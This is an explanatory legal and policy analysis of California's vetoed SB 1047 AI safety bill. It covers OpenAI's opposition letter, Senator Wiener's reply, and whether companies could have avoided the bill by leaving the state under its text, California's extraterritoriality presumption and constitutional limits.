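# Could AI companies have avoided California's SB 1047 by leaving the state? Senator Wiener's reply to OpenAI

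## What OpenAI wrote and what Wiener replied

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train such models to test whether the models could cause a catastrophe, and would have let the state's Attorney General sue companies that didn't comply. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Opponents often objected that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. On 21 August 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called this a "tired argument" in his reply to a letter from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He wrote that moving would achieve nothing because the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered.

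Whether moving would have avoided the bill is a legal question. The answer doesn't settle whether companies or their employees would have left anyway, because a company can leave for reasons other than escaping a statute.

### The bill and its author

Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the State Senate, released an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. He later wrote SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, and in early 2026 he was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

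As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most of its duties on developers of "covered models", roughly those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

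Before releasing a model, a developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek penalties, damages and court orders. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the regulations that updated the bill's thresholds.

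The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May. In mid-August, Wiener amended the bill heavily after criticism from the industry. He dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. On 21 August the bill was waiting for a full Assembly vote, and Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, gave the deadline as 31 August, the end of the session. Anthropic, a rival developer that had objected to the earlier text, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms.

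### OpenAI's case against the bill

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter, which he addressed to Wiener and copied to the Governor, the leader of the Senate and the members of the Assembly who were about to vote. OpenAI also emailed it to journalists, as PYMNTS noted in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, so it was a public statement as well as lobbying.

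Kwon began by saying that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of [the bill's] provisions", above all the aim that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely (OpenAI, 2024). Its disagreement was over which government should regulate them.

Kwon devoted the most space to national security. The bill's safety protocols covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the bill assigned enforcement and compliance to the Attorney General's office and the Board of Frontier Models. Kwon thought such dangers should be left to federal bodies with the expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within the Commerce Department. He wrote that states would spread that expertise thinner if they competed with the federal government for the few people who had it. He also listed international agreements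 that the Biden administration had joined, and argued that the balance between open and closed models involved export controls and investment rules, which he said federal authorities manage best.

That reasoning is strong for export controls and diplomacy, which California does not handle, but weaker for testing models. The bill would have required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute when carrying out their duties. Its new chapter would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and Congress could have passed such a law at any time.

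Kwon also warned of "a patchwork of state laws". He named no other state whose rules clashed with SB 1047, so his worry was about laws that might follow. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he described as mainly federal matters, and left subjects such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, data centers and power plants to the states. As signs of federal progress, he cited three bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. One gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third funded only workforce and teaching programmes.

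### Three predictions about departure

The rest of Kwon's case was economic. He wrote that California's global lead in AI was driving the state's growth, and that the bill put both at risk. This argument contains three different predictions about who or what would leave.

Two of them came from Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Kwon quoted the sentence and wrote that Lofgren had "rightly pointed out" the danger.

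A company can incorporate elsewhere by registering under another state's law, without moving its offices or staff. It can also stay in San Francisco with all its staff and not release its models to Californians. Lofgren's only evidence was Meta's recent decision to withhold its advanced multimodal models from Europe because of the rules there. She gave no example of a company that had reincorporated to escape a safety law, and Kwon did not cite even the Meta case.

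Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" for better opportunities. In this prediction, people leave because growth in California slows, not to avoid a legal duty. Kwon offered no figures to support it, and he did not write that OpenAI itself would leave.

In a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly about the amended bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) raised a related worry that much of the community around open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would move to another jurisdiction. They added that a developer could publish such a model in another state and Californians would still get it over the internet. Press coverage tended to combine these points into one claim. Brice reported that OpenAI had suggested companies would leave to avoid the bill's requirements, a motive that Kwon had not stated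 explicitly.

### Wiener's answers on Congress and national security

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter, but wrote that it had not done so and that "we are skeptical Congress will do so". By OpenAI's logic, he argued, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would have no protection for their data.

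Lofgren and Eshoo had already objected to the privacy comparison. They wrote that they had themselves defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption, but they thought SB 1047 was different because the federal interest in its subject was substantial enough that a state should defer. The two sides agreed that states may sometimes fill a gap, but disagreed over whether the risk of an AI-assisted weapon is the kind of gap a state should fill. Wiener's narrower forecast about Congress has held up well. In February 2026 he was still arguing in Washington that states should be free to act while Congress did not, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

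Senator Scott Wiener replied that testing models for catastrophic abilities "can only strengthen" national security, and he cited two supporters with defence careers: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense. This only partly answers Kwon, who had argued that Sacramento was the wrong place to supervise testing, not that testing would make the country less safe. Shanahan's endorsement comes closer to an answer, because Wiener's office quoted him as praising the bill for tackling these risks "at the state level" and continuing the work of the White House's executive order on AI.

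### Did OpenAI criticize "a single provision"?

Wiener began by saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is not literally true, because Kwon named three provisions (the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models) and objected to a state having them.

He did not object to what they required, though. He never wrote that the tests were impossible, that the audits would cost too much or that the thresholds were in the wrong place. Other opponents had objected to the bill's requirements. Lofgren had argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to support legal liability, that developers would stop releasing open models, and that no entrepreneur would build on a system its developer could shut down. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, had criticized the draft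 clause by clause on 2 August, including its thresholds, its perjury penalty and its vague terms. OpenAI's letter contains very little about the bill itself compared with those letters, and Wiener's line is fair as a comment on that.

Wiener concluded from this that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that safety evaluations and a shutdown capability are "reasonable and implementable". That conclusion is harder to defend, because Kwon had endorsed the intent behind only some provisions and had introduced his objections as "some of our key concerns", so he may have had others. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI shared the concerns in Lofgren's letter, which included the shutdown requirement, although he mentioned her while discussing the economy and may have meant only her economic concerns.

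Wiener also said that OpenAI had repeatedly committed to perform such evaluations, and this claim was better supported. In his letter, Kwon mentions the voluntary commitments on safety and evaluations that the company gave the White House in July 2023. Still, a company can promise to run tests while opposing a law that lets a state sue over them.

### Which predictions the "tired argument" reply met

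Wiener gave two reasons for dismissing the claim that companies would leave. He wrote that the industry had made the same prediction about the privacy law, "with that fear never materializing", and that "locating outside of California does not avoid compliance with the bill."

The legal reason addresses incorporation. If a developer's duties follow from doing business in California, it can't avoid them by registering in Nevada or putting its headquarters in Texas. Wiener (2024) had already made this argument on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor in start-ups, had claimed that companies outside California "will be free from this burden" and would therefore have a massive incentive to move. The doing-business rule answers that claim directly, because the claim is about escaping the law. By late August,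 Wiener was using the same answer on OpenAI's letter, which made a rather different claim.

The rule does not address the risk that companies would withhold models from California. If anything, it makes leaving the California market the only reliable way to avoid the bill, and Wiener knew this. In July he had written that a large lab was covered unless it was going to stop doing business in the state. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, repeated the exception to Lofgren on 11 August, saying that building a model elsewhere would not help unless the company did no business "at all in the fifth largest economy in the world". The press release of 21 August left the exception out. He evidently thought that no lab would leave California completely, which seems a sensible guess. But Lofgren had in mind a company that withholds one model and keeps selling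 everything else, as Meta did in Europe.

The release also did not respond to the prediction that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Wiener restated OpenAI's position as a claim that "companies will leave California", which left out individual people. He could have repeated his July argument that San Francisco and Silicon Valley have a unique critical mass of talent, and that San Francisco "came roaring back" after others had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. His comments to Lofgren also suggest an indirect reply. If the bill bound every large developer alike, California's companies would have no special handicap, and an engineer would gain little by joining a competitor in another state. That would weaken Kwon's prediction but not refute it, since Kwon was worried about slower growth in the industry as a whole.

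All of this assumes that Wiener described his own bill correctly, which Andreessen Horowitz had denied. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that nothing in the text required a developer to do business in California, and that developers could therefore avoid the bill's burdens by moving out of state.

### Passage and veto

The exchange did not stop the bill. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate, which had to approve the Assembly's changes, did so 30–9 the next day. (Wiener's office announced slightly different counts at the time: 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.)

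A month later the Governor vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the public could get "a false sense of security". He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and credited its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, but he did not mention relocation. His economic worry was that the bill might curtail innovation.

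Newsom sided with Wiener on OpenAI's main argument. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Wiener welcomed that passage but complained that the Governor had raised his criticisms only after the time for amendments had passed.

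The Legislature did not override the veto, so no Attorney General tried to enforce SB 1047 against a developer in another state, and no court ruled on whether Wiener or Andreessen Horowitz had read the bill correctly.

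## Whom the bill covered, according to its text

The final text of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom defines a "developer" as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data) above a set level of computing power and cost. A "person" can be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental organization. Neither definition mentions a place, and the phrase "doing business in California" appears nowhere in the bill. Wiener was giving his own reading of the bill when he told OpenAI that it applied to companies doing business in the state.

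Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz had also noticed that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California to be covered, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving away. His conclusion doesn't follow, because leaving out that condition made the definition wider, so a developer that stopped doing business in California would still have been covered. Moving would have helped only if a court had added a territorial limit that the Legislature left out.

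Wiener wrote his reply on 21 August, between two sets of amendments. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the version of 19 August was current that day and was replaced on the 22nd. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same definition of a developer in the 22 August and final versions, with no mention of location. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gives nearly the same definition, also without a location. So does the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill after the mid-August amendments. It would be odd if a territorial condition had been added on 19 August and removed three days later, so the text Wiener was defending almost certainly had none.

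### Duties before training and before release

Developers had to meet the duties on security, shutdown and the safety protocol "before beginning to initially train a covered model", and to name senior staff responsible for the protocol by then. These duties did not depend on a sale or on the location of the computers. A company preparing a training run in Texas would have owed them before it had a model to offer anyone in California.

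The bill's text fits awkwardly with Wiener's rule. A company can't do business with a model it hasn't trained yet, so the rule has to depend on what else the company sells in California. That makes no difference for OpenAI, which already sold ChatGPT there. But Wiener's rule would have exempted the first training run of a new out-of-state company with no products, even though the bill's text covered it.

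The remaining safety duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess the model for critical harms, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards and over making the model's actions traceable to it. The wording covers "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" and does not mention Californian users, so a release to customers in Ohio alone would have triggered these duties. Internal use, such as having the model write the company's own software, would have triggered them too.

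The bill also required anyone operating a very large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. This part doesn't mention a location either. Read literally, the bill would have covered both a developer that rented computers in another state and the owner of those computers.

Only one of the bill's definitions, "critical infrastructure", refers to territory. It means assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A power station in Nevada that supplied Los Angeles could qualify, because the effects of losing it would be felt in California. The definition limits only one kind of critical harm, cyberattacks on such infrastructure. Mass casualties from a biological weapon counted wherever they happened. The definition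 also doesn't narrow which companies had duties.

### Four ways of leaving

If a San Francisco company that trained covered models had moved its headquarters to Texas and kept selling to Californians, it would still have been a developer under the bill because it would still have been training the models. Setting up a separate Texan company to do the training might not have helped either. The bill required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

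The answer, on the text alone, would be the same if the company also moved its staff and training to Texas but still sold to Californians, because the definition of a developer doesn't depend on where anyone works.

The company might instead have kept its staff in San Francisco and withheld the model from Californians, which is close to what Lofgren feared. It would still have had all its obligations under the bill, because the training duties would have applied before it decided where to release the model, and a release anywhere else would have triggered the rest. Withholding also isn't practical for a model whose weights anyone can download. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, pointed out in his *Guide to SB 1047* that a model can't be open in Texas and closed in California. He concluded that if the bill stopped an open release, start-ups everywhere would feel the loss equally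 and would gain nothing by moving.

Finally, the company could leave California and also stop offering its models there. Read literally, the bill covered even this company, as it would have covered a laboratory in Paris that had never had a Californian customer. Wiener never claimed the bill reached that far. He made an exception for a developer that stopped doing any business in the state, but nothing in the bill's wording supports it.

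Selling less in California would not have reduced the possible fine. The bill capped civil penalties at a share of the cost of the computing power used in training, 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could seek court orders without showing any of these. A company with few Californian customers therefore had the most to gain from giving them up, if Wiener was right that doing so would have avoided the bill.

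### How outsiders read the bill

The law firm Foley wrote that the 3 July version of the bill focused on companies training or providing covered models "in California", a phrase Foley added itself. Foley also thought that the bill's passage could affect whether developers moved to a less regulated state, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI would still apply if they did. Foley seems to have assumed that a developer could escape SB 1047 by moving. But under Foley's reading of the bill, a company that moved to Texas would still have been covered if it kept providing its models in California.

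Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) followed the bill's wording more closely. The firm noted that the bill had no "textual nexus" requiring developers to be in California, and did not require that anyone develop, train or offer the models there. It listed this among the possible grounds for challenging the bill in court.

Readers of Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by SB 1047 opponent Dean Ball, had a similar exchange in the comments. One suggested that Washington, Massachusetts or Texas could attract AI companies simply by not passing such a law. Another replied that California had written the bill "to apply nationally" and that a company might have to leave America to escape it. Someone objected that a state presumably can't legislate for the whole country.

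### California's presumption about its own laws

That objection resembles a rule California courts use to interpret statutes. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors from Colorado and Arizona sought unpaid overtime for work they had done in several states for Oracle, a software company then based in California. The Supreme Court of California held that the state's overtime law covered their work in California, but that they could not use the state's Unfair Competition Law to claim overtime for work elsewhere. The judges wrote that courts presume the Legislature does not intend a statute to govern events outside California unless that intention is "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

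The Unfair Competition Law is worded as broadly as SB 1047. It prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" and mentions no place, but the court still applied the presumption "in full force". It then looked at where the unlawful conduct happened. Oracle had decided at its Californian headquarters to treat the instructors as exempt from overtime, but adopting a mistaken policy is not unlawful in itself. The violation was the failure to pay overtime, and the agreed facts did not show that Oracle had paid the wages from California. Oracle's Californian headquarters alone did not bring its conduct elsewhere under the statute.

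A court would probably have asked the same questions about SB 1047. The bill did not say where it applied. Read literally, it would have applied worldwide, but under the presumption, that silence counts against any reach beyond California. The state could have relied on the bill's purpose, since a model trained in Texas can harm Californians as easily as one trained in San Francisco. It could also have cited the clause telling courts to construe the bill liberally, and Wiener's public statements before the final votes that moving would not help. A developer could have replied that one senator's letters do not prove what the whole Legislature intended, and that drafters who wrote "in the state" into one definition could also have explicitly covered developers elsewhere.

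I think the developer would have had the better of this argument, given how little general wording achieved in Sullivan.

A court that agreed would then have applied each duty only to conduct in California. Selling a model to Californians is conduct in California, so a Texas company with California customers would still have had to assess the model before selling it to them, and could not have sold them a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It is less clear that the training duties would have applied. A company that started a training run in Texas without a safety protocol would have acted outside California, and selling the model in California later doesn't obviously change that.

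| What the developer does | Words of the bill alone | Wiener's doing-business rule | If a court applied the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters, still sells in California | Covered | Covered | Covered for sales there and for work still done there |
| Moves headquarters, staff and training, still sells in California | Covered | Covered | Covered for sales there; training duties doubtful |
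| Keeps staff in San Francisco, withholds the model from Californians | Covered | Covered | Probably covered for work done in California |
| Leaves and withholds | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The presumption would have supported part of Ramaswamy's claim, since a company that moved its training out of the state might have escaped the training duties. It would have been less help to a company that stayed in San Francisco and withheld its model from Californians, because that company would have written its safety protocol, or failed to write one, in California. In Sullivan, the court also distinguished earlier cases in which companies operating from California had misled customers in other states. California law applied in those cases because the unlawful conduct took place in California. Releasing a dangerous model from San Francisco to the rest of the country looks more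 like the conduct in those cases than like Oracle's overtime policy.

Employees who moved might have lost some protection too. The bill barred developers from retaliating against staff who reported dangers to the Attorney General, and it set no requirement about where those staff worked. But in 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Sullivan when it rejected the state-law claims of Tayo Daramola, who had also sued under federal laws against retaliation. An engineer transferred to Texas could have had state-law claims rejected for the same reason.

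The judges in Sullivan also made a point much like Wiener's when explaining why Oracle had to follow California's wage law for work done in California. They wrote that a company operating in many states must ordinarily comply with "the law of a state in which it chooses to do business". This principle supports Wiener on sales to Californians, but it doesn't extend California's law to everything a company does elsewhere.

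### Laws that state their reach

Wiener's description of SB 1047 fits the California Consumer Privacy Act, which he cited as his precedent, better than it fits his own bill. The privacy act settles much of the question of whom it covers in one clause, which defines a covered business partly as one that "does business in the State of California". It also exempts the collection and sale of personal data when all of that conduct takes place outside the state.

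New York's RAISE Act, as the state's legislature passed it in June 2025, applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company could therefore take one model outside the law by neither developing it in the state nor letting it operate there, even if it kept selling everything else in New York. Under a clause like the privacy act's, those other sales would keep the company within the law.

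Wiener put neither kind of clause in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarizes it as requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a large one as having annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't specify where the training must happen or where the revenue must come from, so a court applying it to a company outside California would have to decide how far it reaches, which SB 1047 also left open.

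## Whether California could have enforced the bill against companies elsewhere

Even if California's courts had read SB 1047 to cover a developer in Texas, the state would have had to meet two constitutional requirements. Its courts would have needed power over the company, called personal jurisdiction. The state would also have needed the power to regulate what the company did, which the Constitution restricts when the conduct takes place in other states. Selling to Californians is usually enough to establish personal jurisdiction, but it does much less to justify regulating conduct elsewhere.

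### When a Californian court can hear the case

A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is at home there, usually because it is headquartered or incorporated in the state. This is called general jurisdiction, and California courts have it over OpenAI because the company is headquartered in San Francisco. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, a California court would need specific jurisdiction instead. The law firm Reed Smith explains that this depends on the relationship between the defendant, the state and the lawsuit. The company must have deliberately directed some activity at California, and the claim must arise from or relate to that activity.

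This is harder to judge for websites, because a company can serve every state without targeting any of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, addressed this problem in April 2025 in *Briskin v. Shopify*. A Californian who had bought something on his iPhone alleged that Shopify, which processes payments for online shops, had put tracking software on the phone and taken his personal data. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide and had not singled out California.

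The judges ruled that he could sue in California. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes their test, under which a platform's contacts with a state count if they are its "own choice" and not random or fortuitous. The judges also overruled earlier decisions that had required a "forum-specific focus", meaning some sign that the company had treated the state differently from others. They reasoned that this requirement would let a company do business in every state without being open to suit in any of them. The ruling dismayed some internet lawyers, including Eric Goldman, who titled his blog post *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*.

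An AI company that sold subscriptions to Californians from Texas would therefore have been very unlikely to keep an enforcement suit out of California. The Attorney General could have sued in state court, where judges aren't bound by Ninth Circuit rulings but apply the same constitutional standard. The Ninth Circuit decided *Briskin* seven months after the veto, before the bill's first audits would have been due.

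The state would have had a harder case in two situations. First, a Texas company might have withheld its new model from Californians while still selling them older ones. If the Attorney General had sued because the company trained the new model without a safety protocol, the state would have had to show that this claim related to the older sales. Second, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download might never deal with the Californians who use it, so its contacts with the state would be weaker than those of a company with paying subscribers there.

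### Three limits on state laws

Once in court, the company could have argued that California had no power to regulate its conduct, relying mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that some state laws are invalid even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

The law firm Arnold & Porter set out three tests in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, an industry group. A state may not favour its own businesses over competitors elsewhere. It may not directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders, though the scope of this rule is now in dispute. It also may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The last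 test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there.

SB 1047 would very probably have passed the first test. It treated developers in California and elsewhere alike, and a large share of its costs would have fallen on companies in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, so it is hard to call it protectionist. The other two tests are less straightforward, and both now depend on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

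### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

California's Proposition 12 bans in-state sales of pork from breeding pigs confined so tightly that they can't lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Two farming organizations sued, claiming that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig, and cost producers at least $290 million in total. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

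The organizations conceded that Proposition 12 put the same burdens on Californian farmers. They argued for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, and relied on three older cases. New York had kept out milk that dairy farmers in other states sold below New York's minimum price. It had also made distillers affirm that they charged New Yorkers no more than other customers, and Connecticut had required a similar promise from beer merchants. The Court explained that all three laws had protected local businesses from outside competition, and that the cases did not create the broad rule the farmers wanted. It noted that virtually all state laws create "ripple effects" in other states.

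No justice voted for the rule the farmers wanted. Justice Gorsuch wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that companies choosing to sell in various states must normally follow those states' laws. Wiener made a similar point to OpenAI a year later.

The justices split over *Pike*'s balancing test. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against money, while the other six wanted to keep the test. Gorsuch and three others found that the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden, because a producer could change all its pens, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. Chief Justice Roberts and three others disagreed and would have let the claim continue. Barrett agreed with Roberts that the alleged burden was substantial, but still voted against the farmers because she thought it could not be compared with the law's benefits.

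Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Arnold & Porter presented Gorsuch's reasoning about the producers' three choices as the view of the Court, when only four justices had joined it. A developer with evidence of very high costs might therefore have a better chance under *Pike* than the memo suggests. It would still need a majority willing to weigh those costs against protection from a biological weapon, which is at least as hard to value in money as the welfare of pigs.

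The Court also left open whether a state may directly regulate conduct elsewhere. It recognized that judges must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. As Arnold & Porter noted, the Court indicated that a law regulating conduct entirely outside the state might conflict with the Constitution's structure, especially if the conduct neither harmed the state nor was meant to.

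### The case against California's reach

Proposition 12 regulates a sale in California, but SB 1047's first duties applied before a developer began training a model, possibly in another state, and before it had anything to sell. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, objected to laws of this kind in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. He wrote that training a frontier model takes months and "is not a modular process", so a company can't train a different version for each state. If one state changes how training is done, it changes the product for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Much of Wiener's case for legislating was that Congress had failed to act, but Frazier wrote that such a failure gives a state no extra authority. Frazier was writing about laws in New York and Colorado, and he conceded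 that scholars don't agree on which part of the Constitution forbids extraterritorial laws.

Arnold & Porter reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. In its memo, the firm suggests that a hypothetical North Dakota law regulating how companies develop AI anywhere, based on the state's interest in "safe" AI, could be vulnerable. The firm also considers a rule very close to Wiener's. It warns that doing some business or having employees in a state may not be enough to let the state regulate a company's work elsewhere if that work has only minimal effects in the state.

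The memo relies on a 2025 ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. Minnesota had tried to regulate the prices manufacturers charged wholesalers for drugs that eventually reached Minnesotans, even when the sale took place in another state. The court struck this down, holding that *Pork Producers* had not overturned the older cases that barred states from controlling prices elsewhere, and that a challenger didn't have to prove discrimination when a state controlled the price of a sale made entirely outside its borders.

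That ruling would not have bound a court in California, but the memo also cites an older decision from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the court considered a California law that required sellers of art to pay the artist a royalty when a work was resold. It held that the state could not require this for sales in other states, even when the seller lived in California. A San Francisco developer releasing a model only to customers in Ohio could have made the same argument about the release. The analogy is imperfect, since the developer would have done much of its work in California, and it is unclear how much of the decision survives *Pork Producers*.

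Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, made the fullest argument under *Pike*, on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that AI developers lack the choices pork producers had. A developer can't easily guarantee that nobody in a given state will use its model, and can't guarantee it at all if the model is open. It can't write a safety protocol for only one state, because the protocol describes the whole model. It also can't always pass the cost on to customers, since the leading AI companies offer free versions and have "no price to raise". They also doubted the benefits, calling the required assessments and audits costly paperwork and arguing that a malicious company could complete it and still cause harm.

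Perault and Ramaswamy's article also undercuts Ramaswamy's 2024 claim that developers could avoid SB 1047 by leaving California. They discussed AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that also had no territorial limit, and concluded that a developer in Washington State who never did business in California "could still face liability".

### How well the pork decision answers it

Part of the argument applies poorly to SB 1047. Perault and Ramaswamy worried mainly about start-ups without lawyers or compliance staff, but any company that could pay to train a covered model could also afford an auditor.

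Frazier's point about training is accurate but matters less than it first appears. A developer could have met the bill's requirements once and sold the same model in every state. That would have changed how the company worked everywhere, but so would rebuilding all of a pork producer's barns to sell in California, and the Supreme Court did not consider this enough to invalidate Proposition 12. Frazier's objection would be much stronger if another state imposed incompatible requirements.

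A company that offers its model only through its own website or software can block users in California. In its memo, Arnold & Porter called a *Pike* claim "relatively unlikely to succeed" where a company could separate its markets this way. The firm was less sure about open models. A court might treat giving a model away as just one way of doing business, which the Constitution doesn't protect, or it might accept that the developer has no way to recover its costs.

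California's best argument for regulating conduct entirely outside the state would have been the danger to its own residents. A model trained in Texas could help someone attack people in Los Angeles, and Arnold & Porter accepted that significant effects inside a state might justify regulating work done elsewhere. The *Ellison* ruling is weak precedent against such a law because it concerned prices, where the Supreme Court has always been strictest. But the state would have needed to show that the model in question posed a real risk to Californians, and before training begins there is little evidence about what a model will be able to do.

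The closest test of Wiener's phrase is *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, in which business groups challenged two California climate laws that apply to large companies doing business in the state. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, including those of their suppliers. SB 261 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The groups argued that California was regulating far beyond its borders because most of the emissions occur elsewhere. A federal district court in Los Angeles dismissed that claim in February 2025, finding that the groups had not adequately alleged discrimination against outside companies or a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

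The groups also argued that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The district court refused to block the laws on that ground, and the groups appealed. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but let SB 253 proceed. The appeal was about speech, so the suspension did not cast doubt on the earlier ruling about California's reach.

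That ruling gives some support to a law like SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish information. It gives weaker support to SB 1047. A company can report its emissions without changing how it runs a factory in Ohio, but SB 1047 would have required developers to take certain steps before training and prohibited some releases.

The constitutional limits would probably have had much the same effect as California's presumption against applying its laws outside the state. California could have enforced the bill's pre-release duties against any company that sold its model to Californians, but it would have had a weaker legal case for enforcing the pre-training duties against a company that trained its model in another state.

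### Federal challenges up to December 2026

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to form a group to challenge such laws in court. The department announced that group, the AI Litigation Task Force, on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In a memo, the Attorney General gave unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for suing.

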